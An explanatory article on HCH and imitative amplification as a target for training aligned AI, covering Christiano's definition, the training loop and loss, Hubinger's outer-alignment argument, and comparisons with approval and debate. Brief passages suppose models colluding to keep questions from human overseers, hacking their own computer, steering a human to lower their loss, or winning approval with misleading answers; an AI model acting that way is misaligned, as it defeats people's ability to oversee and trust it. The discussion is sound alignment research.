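# HCH (Humans Consulting HCH) as an imitation target for training safe AI

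## What HCH is and where the idea came from

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an imaginary arrangement in which a person answers a question with the help of a machine, and the machine answers exactly as that same person would, given the same machine. Each copy of the person can therefore consult further copies, forming an enormous tree of people who each answer one question. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to build AI systems that try to do what people want), defined HCH in 2016. Alignment researchers have proposed it as something for such systems to imitate. Nobody can build the tree, but a model might learn to behave roughly as the tree would. Proponents hope that this would give a system far more capable than one person and still guided by that person's values. The hope depends on whether a tree of people could solve hard problems at all, and on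 whether it would stay reliable and well-meaning as it grew.

### Hugh and his machine

*Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018), a post first published on 29 January 2016, defines HCH using the example of a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question as Hugh would if he had the machine. In effect, Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. The name is also recursive, since the first two letters stand for "Humans Consulting" and the last stands for "HCH". Christiano credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with suggesting a recursive acronym.

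A tree is easier to picture than an endless regress. Hugh with the original question sits at the root, and each question he puts to the machine opens a branch with another Hugh at the end of it. Each person in the tree is a node: someone who sees one question, may ask further questions, and returns one answer. A node has all of Hugh's knowledge and habits but no idea what the Hugh above was thinking, beyond what the question conveys. (In what researchers now call weak HCH, nodes exchange only text short enough to read, while strong HCH also lets them pass pointers to larger stored material.)

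### Adding eight numbers

Suppose Hugh can cut a list in half and add two numbers, but no more than two. To sum the list 3, 8, 2, 7, 5, 1, 9, 4, he asks the machine for the sum of each half, and the copies who receive the halves do the same.

| Level | The node's question | What the node does | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (root) | Sum of 3, 8, 2, 7, 5, 1, 9, 4 | Asks about both halves, adds 20 and 19 | 39 |
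| 2 | Sum of 3, 8, 2, 7 | Asks about both halves, adds 11 and 9 | 20 |
| 2 | Sum of 5, 1, 9, 4 | Asks about both halves, adds 6 and 13 | 19 |
| 3 | Sum of 3, 8 | Adds | 11 |
| 3 | Sum of 2, 7 | Adds | 9 |
| 3 | Sum of 5, 1 | Adds | 6 |
| 3 | Sum of 9, 4 | Adds | 13 |

Seven nodes on three levels find the total, and each does a single addition that Hugh can manage alone. Doubling the list adds only one level, so 1,024 numbers would take ten levels and 1,023 nodes. Ought, a research organisation that studied how people might divide up hard thinking, gives a similar example in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, in which a worker who must find 351 × 5019 can ask another worker for 300 × 5019.

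The recursion stops because the four nodes at the bottom have questions small enough to answer without asking the machine. In a comment under Christiano's post, Richard Kennaway pointed out that if Hugh responds to a question simply by asking the machine, a perfect imitation of Hugh must do the same. If the root passed on all eight numbers, the next Hugh would pass them on too, and so on. Another commenter, Vaniver, described the result as an "infinite tower that never does any work". Kennaway's remedy was for Hugh to ask only questions that are smaller than his own, by some measure that cannot keep shrinking forever. In the example, the measure is the length of the list, which falls from eight to four to two.

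Most questions have no such obvious measure. For these, Vaniver suggested that Hugh could send along the number of times the question has already been divided, or the whole chain of questions above it, so that a copy can notice when A depends on B, B on C, and C on A again. Hugh could also accept "I didn't know how to make progress" as a reply. Given a mathematical conjecture, Hugh at the root might see that it would follow from three smaller results and ask for a proof of each, and the copies who receive those requests could look for even smaller results. This is wasteful, because copies in different branches cannot communicate and may prove the same lemma thousands of times.

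Kennaway's second complaint, which is harder to answer, was that at best the tree gives the answer Hugh would have reached unaided, only faster. This is plainly right for the eight numbers, since a patient Hugh could do the seven additions one after another. But the thinking in a tree soon exceeds what anyone could do in a lifetime. If everybody has one day and asks ten questions, a tree of ten levels contains about 1.1 billion days of work, or roughly three million years. It is much less certain whether so many separate days add up to anything like one person thinking for three million years. Factored cognition is the hypothesis that they could, because people who each see little of the whole can do hard thinking in small pieces.

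### An attempt to pin down good judgment

Christiano wanted HCH for a philosophical purpose before an engineering one. Someone who wants a machine to do "the right thing" has to say what that is, and a person's first answer to a hard question is a poor guide because people are often ignorant or in a hurry. HCH was the best way Christiano knew to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", the judgment the person would reach after much more and better thought. In the Arbital version of the text, *Humans consulting HCH*, he also called it "a pretty problematic model" with few competitors.

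Christiano had already tried to state an exact goal for an AI in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for defining a goal through a process that would work out what is good, instead of listing good things. Christiano did not think his formalization solved the problem of controlling AI, but it was the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously end terribly if a machine pursued it without restrictions.

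HCH developed directly from the notion of "considered judgment", which Christiano set out in *Implementing our considered judgment*. He assumed an algorithm that predicts extremely well and asked what it should be used to predict. His answer was his considered judgment about a question Q, meaning whatever he would write down after spending a few days on Q. During those days he has all his usual tools, such as programs, experiments and conversations with friends, as well as an oracle that immediately gives him his considered judgment about any other question Q′. That judgment is defined by exactly the same process, starting from Q′.

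In symbols, let J be the function that the oracle computes, from questions to answers, and let R[J] be the function that results when Christiano answers questions with J at his disposal. R[J] ought to be at least as good as J, because he can call on J as often as he likes. If it happens that

J = R[J],

then more reflection of this kind changes nothing, and Christiano said that J reflects his considered judgment. He called this state a reflective equilibrium, after the philosophers' term for a point at which a person's judgments and principles have stopped correcting each other. Hugh's machine satisfies the same equation, with the machine in the place of J. (Such equations can have several solutions, some of them bad, as Christiano accepted.)

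Christiano gave chess as a case where the method clearly works. To find out whether White wins from some position, he goes through White's possible moves and asks J, for each one, whether White wins with Black to play. If any answer is yes, White wins. Positions that are already checkmate need no further questions, so correct answers at the end of the game lead to correct answers for earlier positions. The only complication is that chess positions can repeat, which would make the questions circular. Christiano had no comparable argument for messier questions, such as how best to get to the moon. For those he offered the intuition that being able to consider every intermediate question exhaustively "seems to be very powerful".

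Considered judgment also does not give a person facts, such as the exact weight of Mars, if they lack the evidence and cannot gather it in a few days. Christiano was not very concerned by this, because the person could still correctly judge that they should run an experiment.

### What one has to fix before "HCH" means one thing

In the equation J = R[J], R covers many details of the setup. Christiano held himself and his surroundings constant, so the same few days repeat with only the question and the function J changing. He also limited each question and each answer to a one-gigabyte file. In a comment on Christiano's post, Rafael Harth proposed writing HCH with two subscripts, one for the human and one for the time each human has to think.

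The quality of a considered judgment depends heavily on the thinker's starting ability and on how long they have to think. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano conceded that a four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction, and that his own would be no good either if he had seconds instead of days. A child would not think to ask "How should I approach this question?", and an adult with a few seconds could not take in the answer. A critic could object that adults with a few days may look to some wiser being just as the four-year-old looks to us. Christiano replied that there may be a threshold beyond which a thinker can improve without a fixed ceiling, and that adults are probably past it, though he said scepticism was reasonable.

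HCH also needs a rule for whether a person's time limit keeps running while they wait for replies. If it does, the entire tree must finish within the time given to the person at the top, which Ought noted would defeat the purpose of asking. In the ideal version, each person is frozen until the answers arrive. Real people can't be frozen, so Ought, whose workers have 15 minutes each, preferred to pause the clock and give the task to a new worker after every sub-question, with notes from the previous one.

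HCH also depends on the instructions Hugh is given. If he is told to answer arithmetic questions and refuse everything else, the resulting HCH is harmless but of little use, and very different from the one he makes if he may try any method he can think of. The size of messages also sets limits. Hugh in the example has to be able to read the whole list before he halves it, and Ought pointed out that if all information has to fit into readable questions, nobody could even give the first person a million-item list to sort. The depth of the tree matters too. Ought's version has a budget of n calls to human workers, and each node gives a share of its budget to every sub-question it asks. HCH is the limiting case in which n has no bound. Any tree that an experimenter can actually run is finite, and its results depend on the budget.

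### Three ways to read the proposal

People who argue about HCH often misunderstand each other because they treat it as different kinds of thing. The alignment researcher Adam Shimi tried to clear up this confusion in *Epistemology of HCH*. He first rejected the idea that HCH explains some phenomenon, as a theory explains lightning, because the world has no examples of enlightened judgment to check it against.

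HCH can instead be a philosophical abstraction that cleanly replaces vague intuitions about what enlightened judgment is. We then check it against those intuitions, as scientists check a theory against data. One intuition is that an enlightened judgment should not change unless new information comes in, which J = R[J] captures fairly directly. Another is that an enlightened judgment about a question should answer that question. Drawing on an argument by Joe Collman, Shimi suggested that HCH might not do this, because a thoroughly altruistic Hugh who receives a trivial question could use his reply to pass on something more valuable, such as a cure for a cancer.

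In Shimi's second reading, HCH is an intermediate alignment scheme, more concrete than an ideal and less concrete than a training procedure. He compared it with coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal that defines what someone truly wants as what they would want if they had all the facts, time to consider every option, and enough self-knowledge to catch their own biases. That proposal sets a target without suggesting how to build a machine that meets it, whereas HCH has a structure that engineers can try to approximate. Researchers who read HCH this way assume it would be worth having, and ask how closely a real system could approximate it and what that would require. Shimi placed Ought's experiments with human workers under this reading.

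One can also treat HCH as a model of computation, like a Turing machine, the standard mathematical idealisation of a computer. But nobody can formally define the human in HCH, and Shimi thought that specifying "cooperative" or "reasonable" would be about as hard as specifying human values. Theorists therefore replace the human with an idealised processor and prove what a tree of these processors could compute.

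Research can draw on more than one of these readings, but results under one reading do not necessarily hold under another. For example, a theorem about idealised processors is weak evidence that people could carry out the steps, and an experiment in which strangers divide a task well is weak evidence that a tree of billions would remain honest.

### The vocabulary of training

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values, its parameters. Rather than set these by hand, engineers specify an objective and use an algorithm to search for parameters that do well on it, as *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) explains. The objective is often a loss function, a formula that scores the model's output, with lower scores for better outputs. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the loss.

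In imitation learning, a demonstrator does the task, and the loss measures how far the model's output is from the demonstrator's. If Hugh slips and answers 38 instead of 39, the model gets the lowest loss by answering 38 too. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstration. The model tries something and receives a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The reward can come from a person who rates the output, and the highest-rated output may be one that no person would have produced.

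Christiano's 2016 post described versions of HCH based on imitation, reinforcement learning, and a prediction market. In HCHᴾ, the imitative version, a prediction algorithm P predicts the reply a person would give if they could consult HCHᴾ. In max-HCHᴬ, a reinforcement learning algorithm A looks for the output that would get the highest rating from a person who can consult max-HCHᴬ. None of these versions can be more capable than its underlying algorithm. Christiano did not know whether they would be as capable, but guessed that max-HCHᴬ probably could be and HCHᴾ probably could not. He also thought that a more guarded human would make the system less capable but more likely to reflect that human's interests.

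Four years later, Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took up the imitative version in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). He described a procedure that repeatedly trains a model to imitate a human who is consulting that same model. He wrote that, in the ideal limit, this procedure arrives at HCH, "a massive tree of humans consulting each other".

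Hubinger judged each proposal partly by two kinds of alignment. Outer alignment is about whether we would like a model that really was trying to optimise the training objective. MIT's *Week 2*, from an introductory course, describes the difficulty as getting systems to optimise for what we care about rather than an imperfect stand-in. A reward for sums that a hurried rater accepts is such a stand-in, because a confident wrong total may score as well as a correct one. Inner alignment is about whether the trained model is in fact trying to meet the objective. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger distinguished the loss function that engineers train a model on from the objective that the model learns to follow internally. Suppose a model trains on an honest adviser's answers, and in every training example the honest answer also pleased the person asking. The model may have learned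 to aim at honesty or at pleasing people, and its loss would be the same in both cases.

Hubinger concluded that outer alignment for a model that imitates a person who consults it comes down to whether HCH itself is aligned, and that this probably depends heavily on which people are in the tree and what policy they follow.

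## How a model would be trained to imitate HCH

Hubinger's procedure starts with a human H who answers questions and can consult a model M, which can be useless at first. Hubinger writes Amp(M) for the process of H answering a question with access to M, and calls Amp the "amplification operator". Amp(M) is slower than M but usually gives better answers, because H can ask M several smaller questions and combine the replies. Imitative amplification repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M).

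### The training loop

One pass through the loop has four steps:

1. Draw a question q from the training questions.
2. Give q to H, who may put a sub-question to M, read the reply, choose another sub-question in the light of it, and so on, before writing an answer a.
3. Adjust M's parameters so that M is more likely to give the answer a when it receives q directly.
4. Return to step 1, with the adjusted M as the model that H consults.

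Step 3 is distillation. M learns to give immediately the answer that H took some time to reach with M's help. M does not have to reproduce the sub-questions. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) call the general scheme Iterated Amplification. They expect that the trained model will usually not follow the human's way of dividing the problem. For example, a model that learns from Hugh's sums might add along the list from left to right.

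The training loop also never builds the full tree. HCH uses seven nodes to add eight numbers, but a training pass on the same list uses one person and two calls to M. Those calls replace the other six nodes because M has already been trained on shorter lists.

### The loss

M assigns a probability to every possible answer. A language model does this by assigning a probability to each piece of the answer in turn and multiplying these probabilities. If M gives 3 as the first digit with probability 0.8, and then 9 as the second with probability 0.5, it assigns 39 a probability of 0.4 (ignoring the chance that it adds more digits).

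Let M(a | q) be the probability that M assigns to answer a on question q, and let H(q, M) be the answer that H gives to q while consulting M. The loss is

Loss(M) = −E[ log M(a | q) ], where q ∼ D and a = H(q, M).

D is the distribution of training questions, which sets how often each question comes up, and q ∼ D means q is drawn from D. E is the average over such draws. The logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1 and falls without limit as the probability approaches 0, so the minus sign turns it into a penalty. If Hugh answers 39, the penalty is about 0.01 for a model that gave 39 a probability of 0.99, 0.92 for one that gave it 0.4, and 4.6 for one that gave it 0.01.

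The loss can reach zero only if H always gives the same answer under the same conditions. If Hugh writes "39" nine times in ten and "38" otherwise, M minimizes the loss by assigning probability 0.9 to "39" and 0.1 to "38", but some loss remains. The loss also depends on exact wording. It is higher if M answers "thirty-nine" when Hugh would write "39", so M has to learn how Hugh phrases his answers as well as how he does arithmetic.

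M appears in the formula both as the model that learns and as the model that H consults. In step 3, the training algorithm should treat H's answer as fixed and change only M's prediction of it. Otherwise M could also reduce the loss by influencing what H writes. Hubinger mentions that a model that took account of its effect on H might give simpler and less useful replies, because these would make H easier to predict.

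### Three rounds on the eight numbers

The loop is easiest to follow if it runs in rounds. In each round, Hugh consults a fixed copy of the model while a new copy learns. Suppose the untrained model, M₀, answers "5" to everything. M₁ learns to imitate Hugh consulting M₀, M₂ learns to imitate Hugh consulting M₁, and so on. Hugh can still halve a list and add two numbers, and the training questions include lists of two, four and eight. If each new model learns perfectly, Hugh gives the following answers.

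| Question | Round 1: Hugh consults M₀ | Round 2: Hugh consults M₁ | Round 3: Hugh consults M₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 8 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 3, 8, 2, 7 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 11 + 9 = 20 | 11 + 9 = 20 |
| 3, 8, 2, 7, 5, 1, 9, 4 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 20 + 19 = 39 |

In the first round, Hugh gets the pair right because he needs no help with it. His other answers are wrong, and M₁ learns those too. In the second round, M₁ can add pairs correctly, so Hugh gets the list of four right, but he still gets the list of eight wrong because M₁ gives 10 for each half. M₂ handles lists of four, and after the third round M₃ handles all eight numbers.

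A fourth round would change nothing for these lists, but it would add lists of sixteen. A list of 1,024 numbers would take ten rounds, the same as the number of levels in its tree. Christiano and colleagues describe the same general pattern. The model first copies the simple answers that the human can give alone. With the model's help, the human can then give slightly harder answers, which the model copies in turn. The target stays ahead of the model as long as the human does better with the model's help than the model does by itself.

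### Why perfect training leads to HCH

Suppose that the loss is zero and that every possible question has some chance of coming up in D. M then puts all its probability on H's answer to every question. If M(q) stands for the answer M gives, we have

M(q) = H(q, M) for every q,

or, more briefly, M = Amp(M). This is a fixed point, a way of answering that amplification leaves unchanged. It is also Christiano's equation for considered judgment, J = R[J], with M in the place of J. The tree appears when we expand the right-hand side. H consults M, but M answers exactly as H would when consulting M, so we can replace each call to M with another copy of H, and then do the same for the calls that this copy makes.

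Training can reach the fixed point even if M₀ is useless. After one perfect round, M₁ matches HCH on every question that H answers without help. After two, M₂ matches HCH on every question for which H needs only answers that H can give without help. After n perfect rounds, the model matches HCH on every question whose tree has at most n levels, regardless of M₀. The argument does not cover questions whose trees never end, because M₀'s influence may then never disappear. In such cases there can be several fixed points, and Christiano held that anyone who wants to avoid a bad one must rule it out.

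Hubinger says that imitative amplification leads to HCH only in the limit of a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, which would require infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. No actual training run meets these conditions, so a real M would only approximate HCH. The approximation would probably be good on questions like those M had trained on, but its quality on other questions is unknown.

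### Why the questions have to widen

The loss compares M with Amp(M) only on questions that D produces, so it can be zero even if M answers other questions wrongly. Suppose the training questions are all lists of eight. Hugh asks M about the first half of one list, 3, 8, 2, 7, and M, which was never trained on lists of four, replies "5". It also replies "5" about the other half, so Hugh answers 10, and M learns to answer 10. M and Amp(M) now agree on every training question and the loss is zero, but the answer is wrong and more training on the same lists will not correct it.

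If we add lists of four, the gap moves down a level. M now fails on pairs, so Hugh answers 10 for each list of four and 20 for the list of eight. Correct answers can spread upwards only once the training questions include pairs. (A real network might guess better than "5" on an unfamiliar list, but nothing in the loss would make it do so.)

For this reason, Hubinger requires the training data to grow progressively if the end point is to be exactly HCH. At any moment, M has trained on a finite set of questions, and H's sub-questions, or the sub-questions those lead to, can fall outside it. No one can list them all in advance, because H chooses later sub-questions after reading M's earlier replies, and those replies change as M learns.

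Christiano and colleagues similarly say that, for practical training, D must cover both the questions people care about and all the sub-questions that come up in answering them. They leave the system's designer to construct such a distribution, perhaps starting from a smaller set of questions that are of interest in themselves. The proportions matter too, since D affects how a model of limited size divides its capacity among tasks. If nearly all the training questions were pairs, training would do little to make the model good at anything else.

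### Saving the human's time

So far, every training example has needed a person to read a question, consult M and write an answer, which would be very expensive for a large model. According to Hubinger, M can take H's place on some of the questions, either at a fixed rate or more often when M is confident, and the procedure is still effectively the same. For instance, after the first round Hugh and M₁ both answer "3, 8" with 11, so M₁'s answer is as good a training target as Hugh's.

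But M's confidence can be out of date. M₁ is just as confident that 3, 8, 2, 7 sum to 10, because Hugh gave that answer when he had only M₀ to consult. If M₁ replaced Hugh on this question in the second round, the target would wrongly stay at 10. M needs to predict the answer Hugh would give with the help he has now. One precaution would be to send some questions to Hugh regardless of M's confidence.

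Christiano and colleagues use a separate model, H′, to imitate the human's part of the work. H′ learns from records of which sub-questions the human asked and how the human turned the replies into an answer. It then does the human's job while consulting the current M. Once H′ has learned to halve lists and add two numbers, it can send M₁ the lists (3, 8) and (2, 7), receive 11 and 9, and answer 20 without Hugh. The outdated answer of 10 does no harm, because H′ never queries M₁ for it. H′ should also need much less human data than M would, since dividing a question and combining the replies is easier than answering the whole question. But M's replies keep changing, and H′ has to predict how a human would respond to new kinds of replies, so the human has to keep supplying examples. In their 2018 implementation, Christiano and colleagues collected these examples and trained both models in parallel,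 rather than in separate rounds.

Engineers can also save time by choosing which questions the human sees, which is called active learning. Hubinger worked out one version earlier, in *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA* (IDA stands for "iterated distillation and amplification"). It adds an adversary, a second model that learns to predict how good M's answer to a question will be. When the human splits a question in two, the adversary predicts a score for M's answer to each part. The part with the worse score goes back to the human, who may split it again, and M answers the other part. Because the scores include some random noise, the human occasionally gets the part with the better score instead.

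For the list of 1,024 numbers, this would mean following one path down the tree, so the human would deal with ten nodes instead of 1,023. In a comment on the proposal, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued that the human should see neither, one or both of the parts, depending on how well the adversary predicts M will do on them. If it predicts that M will do well on both, the human need not look at either. These reductions in the human's work depend on the adversary's predictions being right. The proposal raises the possibility that M and the adversary, if they had goals of their own, could cooperate to keep some question from ever reaching a human, which is part of the wider problem of overseeing the learner.

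Sampling some questions more often than others does not change the target if training reaches zero loss, because M must then match Amp(M) on every question that D can produce, however rare. Engineers can therefore heavily favour the most informative questions, as long as no question's probability falls to zero. With limited training, the choice of D matters because M will be less accurate on questions it seldom sees.

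### Predictors, optimisers and markets

The loop produces a model that is an instance of HCHᴾ, the version of HCH built from a prediction algorithm P. Christiano called such versions "realizable", meaning that someone could build them. In a comment on Christiano's post, Rafael Harth constructed HCHᴾ in stages. Stage 0 is P's learned prediction of what the human would say, and each later stage is a prediction that P learns from the previous stage. Every stage needs its own training process, so engineers can approach the limit of infinitely many stages but never reach it.

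Christiano warned that HCHᴾ is "totally different" from P's prediction of HCH. Suppose P is already excellent at arithmetic, and someone describes Hugh's infinite tree to it and asks what the tree would answer for the eight numbers. P can add the numbers and predict 39 at once. It can use any method, including ones Hugh has never heard of, because its only task is to predict the tree's answer. In HCHᴾ, by contrast, P has to predict what Hugh alone would write after reading replies that are themselves P's predictions. If those replies are wrong, even a perfect prediction of Hugh will often be a wrong answer to the original question.

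These mistakes can add up quickly. Suppose that P mispredicts Hugh's step at 1% of nodes, that the mistakes are independent, and that any mistake makes the total wrong. HCHᴾ gets about 93% of eight-number lists right, since 0.99⁷ is about 0.93. For 1,024 numbers, the chance of a correct total is about 1 in 30,000. A real model's mistakes would not be independent, and training on many examples might smooth some of them out, so these figures are only an illustration. Still, they suggest why Christiano expected HCHᴾ to predict HCH generally less well than P would directly.

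HCHᴾ is nonetheless easier to implement. Hugh can answer a question with help from an existing model, and P's prediction can then be compared with his answer. Nobody has ever seen an answer from HCH itself, so a prediction of HCH can't be checked this way. P would have to work from a description of the tree, and its users would have to trust the result.

The market version, HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ, has the same recursive structure as HCHᴾ, but traders do the predicting. They bet on what a human will say when the human can look up the market's predictions on smaller questions. A human would have to answer at least some of the questions to settle the bets. Max-HCHᴬ seeks the highest rating rather than predicting the human's answer. Approval-based amplification trains a model in much the same way.

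### Imitation and approval on one question

An open question shows the difference between imitation and approval better than Hugh's sums do, because the answer he would write to a sum is usually also the one he would rate highest. Suppose Hugh has to say how a clinic could shorten its waiting times.

In imitative amplification, Hugh asks M when the queues are longest and what causes them. M replies that they are longest on Monday mornings, when a single receptionist has to register everyone. Hugh writes "Add a second receptionist on Mondays", and the more probability M gave to that answer, the lower its loss. Hugh does not need to see what M would have proposed. If M gave most of its probability to a better plan that Hugh had not thought of, its loss goes up.

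In approval-based amplification, M first proposes a plan. Hugh reads it, asks M what it would cost and whom it might inconvenience, and scores it. If the second receptionist gets 6 out of 10 and a plan to renew routine prescriptions without an appointment gets 9, reinforcement learning makes the prescription plan more likely, even if Hugh had never thought of it. But a plan that only sounds good may also get a 9, and training will then reinforce that plan instead. This is the main reason Hubinger considers imitation safer.

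With imitation, M sees what Hugh wrote but not how good other answers would have been, whereas with approval it gets a mark for how good its own answer seemed but doesn't learn what would have been better. Hubinger thought that approval might make training more efficient, since judging an answer is generally easier than producing one. But he thought imitation might do equally well if a powerful language model measured how close M's answer was to the human's. Christiano and colleagues trained their model on the amplified system's answers, but suspected that many important applications would instead involve learning a reward from the amplified system and training a model to maximise it.

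The two procedures also have different limits. Hubinger found that approval-based amplification does not, in general, end with the answers that HCH would rate most highly. The newest model maximises the approval of a human who consults an earlier model, which maximised the approval of a human who consulted a still earlier one, and so on. The result is a tree in which humans alternate with models that maximise their approval. Predicting how the tree would behave requires understanding all of those models as well as the people.

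Approval-based training can still lead to HCH if the human marks M's answer only on how close it is to the one they would have given before seeing it. Hugh would write down his own plan for the clinic, then read M's and mark it for similarity. The prescription plan would now get a low mark, however good it was. Hubinger doubted that this would work in practice, because Hugh still has to read M's answer to mark it, and reading it could change how he judges the similarity.

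## The argument that HCH is a safe training target

Hubinger preferred imitation to approval mainly because he thought he could say what a perfectly trained imitator would be like. His argument, from 2020, makes four claims:

1. A training objective is safer if every model that meets it perfectly is trying to do what we want.
2. A model that perfectly imitates a human who can consult it behaves as HCH does.
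3. HCH consists entirely of people, whom we can choose and instruct, so it is probably trying to do what we want.
4. Nobody knows what a model would be like if it were perfect at winning human approval, or at winning debates in front of a human judge.

He concluded that researchers should find out whether imitative amplification works and is safe before giving up on it. The second claim follows from the equation M = Amp(M), but the others are easier to dispute.

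### Defining alignment for perfect models

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, which Hubinger co-wrote, described outer alignment as aligning the loss function with the intended goal. He came to think this was too vague. If it meant that the loss had to restate the goal exactly, outer alignment was probably close to impossible. It was also unclear why anyone should look at the loss function by itself, since a model's safety also depends on the network's design and the details of training.

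His reason was that objectives tend to outlast the techniques for pursuing them. Machine learning has steadily improved at classifying images, for example, but better designs soon overtook the plain convolutional networks once used for it. A good objective could therefore keep benefiting from later progress.

His replacement definition concerns only models that train perfectly. Let 𝓜 be the set of possible models, let L(M) be the loss of a model M, and let L* be the lowest loss that any model in 𝓜 reaches. The loss function L is outer aligned at optimum if

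for every M in 𝓜 such that L(M) = L*, M is trying to do what we want.

The word "every" makes this test demanding. Suppose the training questions are all sums, and two models add perfectly, but one gives dangerous medical advice. Both have the lowest possible loss, so the loss function fails the test. For the same reason, imitative amplification passes only if the range of training questions keeps widening. Hubinger left the questions missing from any finite training set for inner alignment techniques to handle.

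The word "trying" makes the definition more lenient. One reader asked why the definition included it, since an optimal model would surely succeed. Hubinger replied that even HCH would make innocent mistakes, and that he still wanted to call it aligned. If Hugh and all his copies honestly misjudge whether a drug is safe, HCH gives bad advice but doesn't count as misaligned.

Hubinger restated the definition in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (November 2020). It requires a model with the best possible loss on all the data it ever encounters to be "intent aligned", which roughly means that it would do nothing we would judge to be bad if it pursued its apparent aims without mistakes. A reviewer found these definitions confusing and wanted them made precise in at least a toy model, giving the example of a well-meaning AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous AI. HCH could contain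 such a researcher, so an aligned tree is not necessarily safe.

### Why the optimum matters if nobody reaches it

Hubinger cared about the optimum because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes a worse guide once someone tries hard to improve the score. Researchers distinguish four ways this happens. In the examples below, a clinic measures how well it runs by the recorded time between a patient's registration and appointment.

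| Kind of failure | How the measure misleads | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The best scores are partly luck | The week with the shortest waits happened to be a quiet one |
| Extremal | The measure and the goal go together in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones | Waits fall to zero because the clinic turns almost everyone away |
| Causal | The measure and the goal go together, but changing the measure does not change the goal | Good clinics have empty waiting rooms, so the manager locks the waiting room |
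| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the measure | The receptionist registers patients only when a doctor is free |

Hubinger argued that a loss function aligned at its optimum almost entirely rules out the extremal and causal failures, because the link between low loss and good aims still holds at the extreme. The regressional and adversarial failures would disappear in the limit but could still occur before training reaches it.

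A calculation with Hugh's clinic shows why this could favour imitation. Suppose Hugh's ratings of plans are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of one point. If he rates 100 equally good plans, he will overrate the one he rates highest by about 2.5 points on average, or about 3.9 points if he rates 10,000. A model that searches harder for high ratings will therefore tend to choose plans that Hugh overrates by more, while a model that gets better at imitation only gets closer to what Hugh would have written.

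The definition does not guarantee that a model with nearly perfect loss is nearly safe, though. Suppose a model matches HCH on all but one question in a million, and on that question it assigns HCH's answer a probability of 0.01. This adds less than 0.000005 to the model's average loss, but its wrong answer could still be disastrous.

### Comparing the three optima

The optimum for imitation is a tree of people. Hubinger argues that we can trust this tree because all of its "optimization power" should come from the people, since he thinks we can control what they do. It should not come, for example, from ideas that spread through the tree only because they are good at spreading. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute interview, *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI*, he added that AI designers would then not have to settle hard questions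 of moral philosophy, because they could trust a huge tree of humans to work out what is right and do it.

One reader objected that human society is also just a group of humans, and often does things that no single intelligent person would choose to do. Researchers have since devised many thought experiments about whether an HCH tree would stay well-meaning. Hubinger did not try to settle that question in his post and asked doubtful readers to assume that it would.

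When models are trained for approval, the optimum contains models as well as people. Suppose the newest model, M₃, proposes a plan for the clinic, and Hugh asks an older model, M₂, what the plan would cost. M₂ was trained to give answers that Hugh approved of while consulting M₁, which was trained the same way with a still older model. Hugh is therefore relying on one model trained for his approval to check another. If he tends to approve of reassuring cost estimates, M₂ has learned to give them, and its estimate will make M₃'s plan look better than it is.

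In debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers, and training rewards the copy that convinces a human judge. Each copy is meant to expose the other's bad arguments, making the judge harder to fool than with only one adviser. At the optimum, the first debater defends whichever answer is most likely to win. This is safe only if honest and helpful answers are the most likely to win.

Hubinger doubted that they always would, because a false claim may be more persuasive than a true one or give an opponent less to attack. Suppose a true explanation of the clinic's queues has five parts, and the judge rejects the whole explanation if an opponent casts doubt on any of them. If the opponent has an independent 10% chance of casting doubt on each part, the true explanation survives 59% of the time. A false explanation with one part survives 70% of the time if the opponent has a 30% chance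 of casting doubt on it. Hubinger says that letting debaters cross-examine each other might reduce this advantage, but that whether honesty wins in the limit is "a very open question".

Debate has an advantage that Hubinger's comparison leaves out. Training on questions sampled from an amplification tree may never reach an error deep inside it, whereas a debater who wants to win has a reason to lead the judge there. If one sum is faulty in the tree for 1,024 numbers, a randomly chosen node has a 1 in 1,023 chance of being that sum, but a debater who knows where it is can reach it from the root in at most nine steps.

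Hubinger's comparison is persuasive about what each optimum is made of, but less so about what each would do, because nobody has observed either a tree of billions of people or a perfect debater. Still, we know a good deal about individual people and how instructions affect them, and we can at least reason from that to larger groups. We know much less about how a perfect maximiser of approval would behave.

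### Perfect answers and other kinds of harm

A commenter called Ofer objected that no loss function could satisfy Hubinger's definition. For any model with the lowest loss, we can imagine a second model that gives the same outputs but first hacks the computer it runs on. The second model has the same loss but is not trying to do what we want. Ofer later allowed that the objection might fail if the loss depended on something besides the model's output, such as its internal complexity.

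Hubinger answered that a model's inputs and outputs should include every channel through which it can affect the world, so hacking the computer would count as an output. He also held that a model's ability to tamper with its own loss is part of how the engineers have specified that loss, and is therefore an outer alignment failure. These answers preserve the definition but make it harder for an actual loss function to satisfy. The loss in imitative amplification compares only the text of two answers, so the engineers would also have to measure the second model's hacking or make it impossible.

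Perfect prediction can also be harmful in itself, depending on what the model predicts. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* describes a system that predicts everything a camera will see, while people act on its predictions. The system might get the lowest loss by reporting predictions that lead people to make the world more predictable, and a world without people would be very predictable. Imitative amplification avoids a similar incentive only because training treats the human's answer as a fixed target.

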